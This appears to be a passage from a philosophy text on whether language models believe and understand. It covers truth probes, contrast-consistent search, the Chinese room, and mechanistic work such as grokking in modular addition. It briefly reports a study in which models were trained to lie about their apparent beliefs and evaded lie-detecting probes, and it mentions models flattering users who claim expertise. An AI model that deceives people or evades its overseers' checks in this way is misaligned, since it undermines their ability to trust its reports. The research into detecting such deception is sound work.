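An agent that searches the web, runs a program and corrects its plan when a test fails meets much of Shanahan's condition. It still lacks our history of learning language by living among other speakers. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes a family of arguments on which behaviour counts as evidence of a mental capacity only if the system has a certain causal history. Such a requirement needs defending, and Block's Martians make it hard to defend, because their history is nothing like ours. Shanahan could answer that talk of the Martians' beliefs has a point because we trade and share a culture with them. But then a system's current interaction with us is what matters, and agents increasingly interact with us.

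### Whether belief requires consciousness

Some philosophers hold that a system without conscious experience cannot believe anything. They can accept that people keep their beliefs in dreamless sleep, because a sleeper is still disposed to feel surprise or conviction once she wakes.

Schwitzgebel supports taking experience seriously with the example of someone who says that dungarees are hideous and never wears them, but feels secret delight whenever she sees a pair. We would hesitate to say that she really finds them hideous, because we care about what people feel as well as what they do. The example shows that experiences that conflict with a belief can count against attributing it to someone, but not that having no experiences would. Feeling also matters more to judgments of taste than to most beliefs, since believing that Paris is the capital of France involves very little feeling.

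Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if advanced aliens made contact with us, we could know that they had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. Declan Smithies and Eden Lin have defended the view that states such as knowledge and desire require consciousness, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe this as a minority position. The alien example is persuasive but not decisive, because someone who ties belief to experience could say that the aliens' behaviour is evidence of both belief and experience. The real test is whether we would still say that the aliens had beliefs after learning that they felt nothing, and Schwitzgebel thinks that people's intuitions about such cases probably differ.

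If belief requires consciousness, whether language models believe anything depends on whether they are conscious, and there is no agreed test for that. Schwitzgebel expects that people will go on attributing beliefs to machines anyway. Suppose a nursing robot leaves a patient's pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. At pill time the robot returns to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether somebody has moved them. It is natural to explain that the robot went to the drawer because it thought the pills were there. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will find the asterisk in "believe*" too much trouble to pronounce, and that "believe" will gradually come to mean what "believe*" means now. It would then be correct to say that the robot believes things, but this would not show that it has beliefs in the present sense of the word.

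## Belief as an inner representation that guides behaviour

To decide whether Schwitzgebel's nursing robot believes that the pills are in the drawer, a dispositionalist asks what the robot is disposed to do and feel. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske would also have required the robot to have an internal state that means that the pills are in the drawer and plays the right causal role.

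The role matters because a desire can have the same content. A robot that wants the pills to be in the drawer will put them there, while one that believes they are in the drawer will go there when it needs them. Philosophers often describe this difference as having the same inner sentence in a "desire box" or a "belief box", where each box stands for a way of using the sentence, not a place in the head. To believe something is to take it as true and use it accordingly. Fodor also required beliefs to lead to one another in the ways common sense expects. If the robot believes that the pills are in the drawer and that the drawer is in the kitchen, it should be able to conclude that the pills are in the kitchen.

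Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have states with content but are less sure that these states guide behaviour as beliefs do. A state that guides a model's answer to one prompt but has no effect when a user rewords the question may be too unstable to be a belief. Even so, they expect representationalists to be able to settle the matter more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a model.

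### Inner sentences and distributed patterns

Fodor thought that beliefs involve sentences in a language of thought. The meaning of an inner sentence depends on what its parts mean and how they are arranged. One argument for this view is that anyone who can think that Ana taught Ben can also think that Ben taught Ana. This is easy to explain if thoughts are inner sentences, because the two thoughts use the same parts in a different order.

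Neural networks do not seem to store each piece of information separately. What a model has learned about Paris depends on many weights, and most of those weights also affect its output on other subjects. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that this kind of storage is incompatible with belief as common sense understands it. Suppose a woman believes that the kettle is boiling and that her phone is in the kitchen. Either belief could make her go to the kitchen, and common sense holds that there is a fact about which one did. If all her stored information contributes to everything she does, no separate item could have been the cause. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs either.

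Anyone who accepts that argument should deny that a language model on its own has beliefs, although an agent that saves English sentences in a file might still have some. Chalmers does not require a language of thought or a system built around separate beliefs. He also counts map-like states, such as a mouse's representation of where things are, because they can be accurate or inaccurate without being sentences. His position seems more reasonable, because it would be strange if a discovery about how the brain stores information could show that nobody had ever believed anything.

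Some evidence suggests that researchers can locate a single fact in a model. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues gave GPT-J, an early open model, the words "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name until the model stopped outputting "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. When researchers altered that layer to favour "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. The edit seems to have changed what the model outputs after a certain phrase more than it changed any general view about where the tower is. The travel advice looks like the result of replacing one belief with another, but the input "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "The Eiffel Tower".

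A model may form something closer to an inner sentence while it processes text. Feng and colleagues, whose work Chalmers also describes, trained one probe to find names in a model's activations and another to find countries. A third matched names to countries, using a part of the activations where linked items have similar values. Together, the probes could recover a proposition such as *Greg lives in Italy*. A model could therefore have structured occurrent beliefs even if its dispositional beliefs are spread across its weights.

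In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the content of a representation from its *vehicle*, the part or activity that carries the content. They doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists, similarly, may study molecules, cells or organs depending on what they want to explain. If they are right about networks, failing to find a single place where a model stores a belief about Paris is only weak evidence that it has no such belief. A representationalist still needs to find some vehicle, and evidence that the model takes its content as true.

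### How a truth probe works

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and that the model uses in producing its output. They prefer this to the usual ways of measuring human beliefs. One of these is to offer people money for correct forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and may have no interest in it. They add that models provide little behaviour to study, though this is less true now that agents carry out long tasks.

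Researchers usually look for the tag with a truth probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a standard version of the method:

1. Collect statements whose truth is settled, half of them true and half false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia".
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer for the final token, by which point attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study, this gives 4,096 numbers.
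3. Subtract the average of these lists from each list. Call the result for one statement *h*.
4. Train a linear classifier, which is a list of weights *w*, so that p(true) = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*·*h*)) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.
5. Test the classifier on statements that it did not see in training.

The classifier computes *w*·*h* by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The classifier never receives the words of the statement. Researchers call *w* a *truth direction* because moving the activations along it raises the classifier's probability for "true".

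Researchers often score a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the false statement higher scores 0. For simple statements about where cities are, probes on Llama-3.1-8B were almost perfect from the fourth of its 32 layers.

### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained this way needs people to label which statements are true, so it might learn to detect what people think is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this problem with a method called contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

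The method begins with a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and pairs it with each answer. This produces a statement *x* ("yes") and its negation *not-x* ("no"). The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one set comes from texts ending in "yes" and the other from texts ending in "no". To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average of the "yes" activations from each "yes" example, and did the same for "no". They then looked for a linear classifier that made the following quantity, the *loss*, as small as possible on average:

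L = [p(x) − (1 − p(not-x))]² + [min(p(x), p(not-x))]²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second is the square of the smaller probability, and penalises a classifier that gives both answers substantial probability. Here are some possible outputs for the question about cats.

| p(x): cats are mammals | p(not-x): cats are not mammals | First term | Second term | Loss |
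|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, 1 − p(not-x) is 0.8, so the gap is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. The method then averages 0.9 and 0.8 to get 0.85, which counts as a yes. The third and fourth rows show why the loss needs both terms, since a useless classifier can make either term zero on its own. The last two rows show a limitation, because the loss is the same whether the classifier gets everything right or everything wrong. Burns and colleagues scored whichever labelling was more accurate, though they also described a way to choose between the two labellings using statements joined with "and".

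In tests by Burns and colleagues in 2022, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten sets of questions, leaving out a model that had trained on most of them. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of a prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's internal information seemed to stay the same when its output got worse.

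Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that such probes failed on negated sentences, so the probes were not simply detecting whether a sentence was true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained accurate probes on statements such as "Penguins can fly", but none of their statements contained negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on one set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The method of Burns and colleagues also failed on negations.

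*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) gives one reason the unsupervised method is fragile. The method subtracts the averages, which removes the most prominent difference between the "yes" and "no" texts, and then treats the next most prominent difference as the model's knowledge, though it could be something else that happens to differ between them.

### What a probe would have to find

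In response to these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for a representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that what researchers decode from the representation be mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain why it performs so well, and false beliefs would rarely explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a system trained on most of the internet should believe. Researchers test for accuracy by running the probe on settled facts, which excludes many of the questions on which people would most like to know a model's view, such as whether humans have free will.

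Even if a probe is accurate, it could be tracking what most Westerners believe, or what anyone could easily verify online, rather than what the model believes. Testing it on common misconceptions may not settle which. If the probe marks a popular falsehood as true, it may be tracking popular opinion, or it may have correctly detected that the model believes the falsehood.

*Coherence* requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. A probe that gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.95 should give about 0.05 to "Paris is not in France". It should also give about the same probability to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and work on sentences that join several claims. If it gave very different results for two ways of stating the same thing, researchers could not say what the model believed. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts.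 For example, the probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd and that it is even should add up to 1. But coherence alone is too weak a requirement, because the claims that are true in a consistent piece of fiction also fit together.

Recent work largely explains probes' trouble with negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that it depends more on the model than on the kind of probe. Poulis and colleagues found that it also depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on positive statements about cities scored close to 0 on negated ones. It was almost always wrong, as one would expect if it detected whether a city and a country go together and ignored "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both. Bürger and colleagues had earlier proposed that models have one direction for truth in general and another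 that reverses for negated statements. Poulis and colleagues think this describes a stage partway through the computation.

Probes fail on some combinations of facts. One trained on simple statements about cities could not reliably determine whether exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. A probe trained on the counting statements scored 0.82, so the model's activations did contain some of the information, but in a different form. Probes for arithmetic also got much worse as the number of operations grew from one to three.

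These failures are weaker evidence against belief than they seem. A person has no belief about (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) until she works it out, and a small model may not work it out while reading the sentence. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could answer correctly, and their largest model had about 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the best current ones. A bigger problem for attributing belief is that asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. So if a model has a single internal marker for truth, changing the prompt can change that marker's direction.

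*Uniformity* requires the same method of decoding to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on job candidates or numbers. The reason for this standard is partly practical. Researchers want to learn what a model believes about questions they can't answer, and only a uniform representation lets them use a probe trained on questions they can. A model that tracked the truth in a different way for each subject could still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of belief. Uniformity alone is not evidence of belief, since a direction that recorded how common a sentence's wording was might also work the same way for every subject.

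Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested uniformity on Llama-3.3-70B, using truths of definition, fact, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the others. But it is not obvious that the probes detected belief. They may have detected whether a sentence is correct by whatever standard applies to it. Someone who accepts that Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor, for example, believes something about a story, not about a real person called Frodo.

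The same probes scored only about 0.55, hardly better than guessing, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the kinds of example together did well on all of them, so a general direction does exist, but training on one kind is not enough to find it. The probes failed less badly on models that had only been pretrained, which suggests that post-training moves the representation of this kind of flattery away from those of other falsehoods.

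*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation, in a way suited to belief, when it produces its output. A probe alone cannot show this, whether in Othello-GPT or in any other model. Use alone also does not make a representation a belief, because a model uses its representations of grammar too, and perhaps of the user's mood.

Researchers can test whether a representation guides behaviour by editing the activations, as in the Othello experiments. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked models whether statements were true, moved the activations from the "true" side of the supposed truth direction to the "false" side, and checked whether the answers changed. The results are harder to interpret for belief than for the Othello board, because the effect a changed belief should have also depends on what the model is trying to do.

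Recent evidence suggests that the general truth direction, though the most uniform candidate for a tag, is not the direction that best guides the model's output. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. A representationalist could say that the model has several narrower kinds of belief-like state, but that would give up the single tag that made probing so attractive.

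### When the truth direction reverses

People's beliefs are also fairly stable over time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require this of models, partly because a model should sometimes change its view when a conversation provides new information.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how a truth direction changes during a conversation. They gave their main model, Gemma 3 27B, yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and found a direction in its activations that separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added a few examples of reversed answers. The activations reversed along that direction, so that wrong answers fell on the "true" side. The direction had apparently been tracking which answer the situation called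 for, which in ordinary conversation is usually the true one.

They next trained a probe on examples with and without the opposite-day prompt, so it had to find something that stayed the same in both. They used it while replaying other conversations, including one in which a chatbot talks about being conscious and one in which it ends up describing itself as a god. The probe's results stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but reversed for questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. This happened even when another model had written the conversation, but a story clearly presented as science fiction had much less effect.

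The model more likely adapted to a role that the conversation had set up, as Lampinen and colleagues suggest, than changed its mind about itself. If so, a probe can pass a demanding test and still fail to separate what the model takes to be true from what its character should say. In their persona experiments, Sturgeon, Africa and Black found much less movement when a prompt told a model to play a historical figure. The two studies used different probes and prompts, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, someone using a truth probe in a long conversation cannot assume that a reading of "true" means what it meant at the start.

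### Propositional interpretability

A truth probe is at most a small part of what Chalmers calls *propositional interpretability*, the project of explaining an AI system through its attitudes to propositions. His long-term goal is a *thought logger*, which would take the computational facts about a system and list its most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log would be impossible if the system had infinitely many dispositional beliefs, but a log of its occurrent attitudes might still be possible.

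The project has a precedent in David Lewis's 1974 problem of how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean, given every physical fact about him. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to go on, but someone interpreting a neural network can also use its weights, activations and training history.

Chalmers thinks an interpreter should consider both the information a state carries and how the system uses it. Truth probes are of limited help with a thought log, because they need a list of propositions to test, and it is unclear how to extend them to goals.

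A *sparse autoencoder* does not require a list. It is a second network that represents a model's activations using a few features from a set of millions. One such feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model keep bringing up the bridge. But the feature represents only the concept of the bridge, so finding it does not show what the model believes about the bridge, if anything.

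The reasoning that many models write out before answering is already in sentences, and sometimes includes goals and probabilities. Chalmers warns that it often misdescribes how the model reached its answer and leaves a lot out. He concludes that each method captures something useful but none is yet close to producing a thought log.

### Why inner evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that looking inside a model is not enough to identify its attitudes. Their main example is acceptance, which does not require belief. An accepted claim can affect what a model outputs, apply across many subjects and fit with the model's other commitments, so a state could do well on all four standards without being a belief. In people, the two usually differ in that belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake.

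Suppose a probe shows that a travel agent's chatbot treats a train as running on time. To find out whether it believes this or has only accepted it, a researcher could change the stakes. The chatbot might plan a day trip on that assumption but decline to rely on it when the user has to catch a flight. The researcher could then show it a notice that the train is late. A single reading from one prompt could not reveal any of this, and Friedman and Duede think it would also miss *fragmented* beliefs, which someone uses in some situations but not others.

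An example from neuroscience concerns weakly electric fish, which change their electric fields when they meet to avoid interfering with each other's ability to sense objects. Scientists studied this by applying signals across the fish's whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, and that signals from prey cover a smaller part of the body. When they tried these smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

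Williams and colleagues make a milder version of the point. Researchers who look for mechanisms already depend on behaviour, because they learn what a component does by changing it and observing the output. Careful behavioural studies can also show them what needs explaining and rule out some explanations. This version seems better. Friedman and Duede are right about a probe used on its own, but researchers can also use one while varying the stakes, the evidence or the role a model is playing. Lampinen and colleagues did something of this kind, and learned more about their probe that way than from its accuracy on science questions.

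Researchers also need behavioural evidence to check the probes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they apparently believed. The evidence for the hidden beliefs came from the models' written reasoning and their behaviour on other tasks. Probes that had done well at detecting lies told on instruction did much worse on these models. A second model that read the written reasoning was right 82% of the time, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. A representationalist can accept that conclusion, and agree that we need behaviour to find out what a model believes, while still holding that the belief is an inner state.

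## What it would take for a model to understand

A model might meet every condition for believing something and still not understand it, as often happens with people. For example, a pupil may believe a teacher who says that the area of a triangle is half its base times its height, yet have only a hazy idea of what "height" means when the triangle leans to one side. Grimm (2009) says in *Understanding* that understanding the world takes more than acquiring true beliefs about it. What more it takes depends on whether one is trying to understand a sentence, a subject or why something is so.

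### Sentences, reasons and subjects

To understand a sentence is to know what it means. Understanding a sentence doesn't require believing it, since anyone who understands "The Moon is made of cheese" will reject it. A pupil can also believe a sentence on trust without fully understanding it.

A pupil who has learned exactly what "height" means may still have no idea why the formula for the area of a triangle is true. She will see why when somebody shows her that two copies of any triangle fit together into a parallelogram with the same base and height. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, describes the same step for an eclipse, from knowing that it occurred to understanding why. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people take this step by learning the cause. That account is incomplete, because nothing caused the triangle formula to be true, and because someone can learn the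 cause of an eclipse by rote. A better sign of understanding is the ability to solve a new problem. A pupil who understands the triangle formula can probably work out the area of a trapezium with parallel sides *a* and *b*. Two copies again make a parallelogram, with base *a* + *b*, so the area of the trapezium is half of (*a* + *b*) times the height.

Understanding a subject, such as geometry or the US Civil War, means seeing how the truths about it fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this with knowledge, which can be isolated. Someone can know that it is raining without knowing why, or when it will stop. A pupil who has memorised the area formulas for twenty shapes has twenty true beliefs, but she understands area better if she can see how most of the formulas follow from the one for a rectangle.

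Philosophers disagree about which connections we grasp when we understand something. Carl Hempel held that we explain why a metal bar rusted by deriving a statement about the rust from a law and some facts about the bar and the air. On this view, we understand the rusting by grasping relations between statements. Others think we grasp how the rust itself depends on the moisture. Hempel's view makes understanding easier to achieve for a model trained on text, because the text contains many statements and inferences. The rival view also requires the model's states to be about rust, which raises the dispute over grounding again.

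A feeling of insight is a poor guide to whether someone understands. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, conspiracy theorists have a rich sense of understanding what is going on. Henk de Regt has argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for real understanding. If he is right, a model that never felt anything could still understand, and a model's writing "Now I see" would be no evidence that it understood.

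### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against understanding in computers concerns language. In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so, because the programmers had given it a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said these programs literally understood the stories.

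In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, a language he doesn't know. He follows rules, written in English, for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which ones to pass back out. Unknown to him, the batches are a script, a story and some questions, and the symbols he passes out are answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

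His target is "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a short version of the case against it:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

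In 1984 Searle gave a more general argument:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they operate on symbols by their shape and not their meaning.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Formal operations are not enough, by themselves, for content.
4. Therefore, programs are not enough, by themselves, for minds.

Searle intends the room to support the third premise. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands stories in English well, in French less well and in German less well still. But he writes that a computer's understanding "is zero."

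The *systems reply* is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the symbols and the scratch paper, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. Jack Copeland replies that parts of our brains may solve equations when we catch a ball, although we can't solve them ourselves. David Cole argues that if visitors asked the room in Chinese what it had eaten for breakfast or what it thought of Mao, the replies would not express Searle's memories or opinions. So any understanding the program produces would belong to someone other than Searle, even if both are in one head. Searle objects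 that the only reason to believe in this second understander is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. The systems reply seems to show that Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle the matter, but it gives no positive reason to think that the system understands.

According to the *robot reply*, the room fails to understand because it is cut off from the world. A computer that controlled a robot with a camera and arms could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle pointed out that this reply already concedes that understanding is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he knows neither fact and is still only following rules about shapes. Jerry Fodor replied that this shows only that a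 man shuffling symbols in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world. Some other link might be the right kind, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which.

### What changes when the program is a trained network

Nobody wrote the rules that a language model follows, but Searle could still follow them. With a printout of the weights and an enormous amount of time and paper, he could do the arithmetic for each token and produce fluent Chinese. He would learn no Chinese from this, so the second premise of the short argument still stands, and the dispute about the systems reply remains unresolved.

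Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed that Searle's room understands nothing but thought that a brain-like network might, because it transforms vectors rather than applying rules to symbols. They also distrusted the intuition behind the argument, and compared it to that of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He is wrong because he is waving the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. Searle had already considered a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined running it by opening and closing the valves on a vast system of water pipes, and found it absurd that he and the pipes together could understand Chinese. This is less convincing than the original room, where he could at least report on his own understanding, whereas nobody knows what to expect of a set of pipes as complicated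 as a brain.

Training gives more reason to doubt the premise that programs are purely formal. A program written down as a list of instructions is purely formal, but a running program is a physical process with causes and effects. Chalmers illustrates this with a parody argument that following a recipe can't produce a crumbly cake, because recipes are only strings of symbols and strings of symbols are not enough for crumbliness.

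A running machine could still be insensitive to meaning. When a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word that means "love", the pitch breaks the glass, not the word's meaning. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, takes this example from Dretske and argues that the Chinese room is insensitive to meaning in the same way. The room also lacks flexibility, but that is the lesser problem, since Bender and Koller's octopus learns flexibly and still seems not to know what the messages mean.

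On Dretske's theory, learning can supply what is missing. If an animal learns to reach upwards whenever a certain brain state occurs, because that state reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead, then what the state indicates helps to explain why it causes reaching. Teleosemantic theories allow that training could select a network's states in a similar way. If it does, a defender of language models can accept Searle's conclusion, which is about programs *by themselves*, and say that a trained network also has a history, which gives its states content. Searle would probably reply that the history makes no difference to what the machine is doing now.

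### Three tiers of understanding

If understanding means grasping connections, researchers can look for those connections inside a model. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz do this in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, where they distinguish three tiers of understanding and cite a mechanism for each.

A model has *conceptual understanding* when it connects the different forms in which one thing can appear. It does this through features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations. The further the activations extend in a feature's direction, the more strongly the model represents the thing. For example, researchers found a feature for eyes that responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of computer code that draw eyes. For a feature to be like a concept, it should also affect what the model does.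 The Golden Gate Bridge feature does this. When researchers strengthened it enough, Claude 3 Sonnet described even its own physical form as the bridge.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects features in ways that match the facts. Its mechanism is mostly in the part of each layer that processes one vector at a time. One set of weights combines the features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into a feature for the bridge. A threshold then blocks weak activations, and a second set of weights adds features such as "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". A model can also track changing facts, as Othello-GPT does with the board.

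*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. Its mechanism is a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out a general procedure. Beckmann and Queloz don't count a simple circuit called an induction head as principled understanding, because it doesn't connect any facts. An induction head completes repeated patterns. When "Michael" appears again after an earlier "Michael Jordan", the circuit finds the earlier "Michael", looks up what came next and raises the probability of "Jordan". It does the same with random tokens, so it has not merely stored common pairs of names.

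The lowest tier roughly corresponds to understanding words, and the highest to understanding why. The middle tier is harder to place. Linking the bridge to San Francisco involves only a single fact, and most philosophers would call that knowledge, or perhaps only belief. The middle tier begins to look like understanding when the facts form a system, as they do for the squares of an Othello board.

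### How a network learned to add on a circle

The best example of the top tier is the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition. The numbers ran from 0 to 112 and then started again, so 55 + 71 was 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The network's training data included some of them with their answers, but no statement of the rule. The network first memorised these examples, then switched to a general method. Its accuracy on sums outside the training data rose to nearly 100% only late in training, a jump researchers call *grokking*.

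The method it had learned is easier to follow on a clock face. Each hour is a twelfth of a full turn, so 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which ends at the same point as 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. Turning past the top of the clock does the job of subtracting 12. With 113 numbers, each number *a* corresponds to an angle of 2π*a*/113. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles α and β using the standard formulas:

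cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), where *k* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer.

One circle isn't enough to single out the right answer. On a slow circle, neighbouring answers score almost the same as the right one. A faster circle separates the neighbours but gives high scores to some answers that are further away. Here are the scores for 55 + 71 on circles with *k* = 1 and *k* = 20, values chosen only for illustration.

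| Possible answer | Slow circle (*k* = 1) | Fast circle (*k* = 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The slow circle gives 13 and 14 nearly the same score, and the fast one gives 13 and 30 nearly the same score, but 13 clearly has the highest total. The trained network added up the scores from five circles.

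The network moved from memorising to a general method because of *weight decay*, a penalty in training for large weights. Storing thousands of separate answers takes more weight than one general method. To see when the change happened, the researchers took copies of the network from different points in training. They switched off the parts that did the circular addition and measured how accurate the network was using only memorised answers, then did the reverse. The general method had formed gradually while accuracy on new sums was still poor, so test scores alone would have dated the change too late. Accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

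Beckmann and Queloz argue that the circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding because it brings many facts under one principle and extends to new cases. A pocket calculator does this too, and few people think it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that engineers put the method into the calculator, whereas the network arrived at its own during training. That difference is real, but it concerns how the network got the method more than what it can do with it. The pupil who understood the triangle formula could apply the same idea to a trapezium, whereas this network can only add numbers from 0 to 112. The circuit is therefore better evidence that training can produce a general method than that the network understands why the method works.

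### Many mechanisms at once

Large models rarely use only one method. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates that the answer is around 92, another determines that it ends in 5, and a third determines that its last two digits are 95. These mechanisms converge on 95, which the model outputs. When the same model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway raises the probability of sports in general, while another starts from the name and favours basketball.

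The mechanisms vary greatly in quality, from memorised passages and shallow associations to general procedures. A model may have a better mechanism whose effect on the output is outweighed by that of worse ones. For example, if all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions (provided there are any apples). Researchers found a circuit that handles the logic of such arguments correctly. But models were less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one about apples, edible fruits and fruits, because other mechanisms responded to the implausible premises and outweighed the circuit.

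Another study found that the mechanisms models use to recall memorized material are partly separate from those they use to reason. Merullo and colleagues removed weights that matter for only a few inputs. The models got much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but they largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in the prompt.

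Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone, so they don't think there is a single answer to whether models understand. A model may have a concept of addition and a procedure for finding the last digit of a sum, but only roughly estimate the rest. We can say what kind of understanding it has and how much this contributes to its answers. People also rely on rules of thumb, but they can notice when one has misled them and look for a principle that covers more cases. Beckmann and Queloz think models lack this drive towards simplicity. That is plausible for the computation behind a single token, but less clearly true of a model that writes out its reasoning and corrects it.

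### Whether success shows understanding

Many people find all this beside the point because the models perform so well, and they naturally ask how the models could do so without understanding anything. According to Millière and Buckner, language models reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The best models match or exceed people on examinations in graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. Models now also prove theorems that nobody had proved before.

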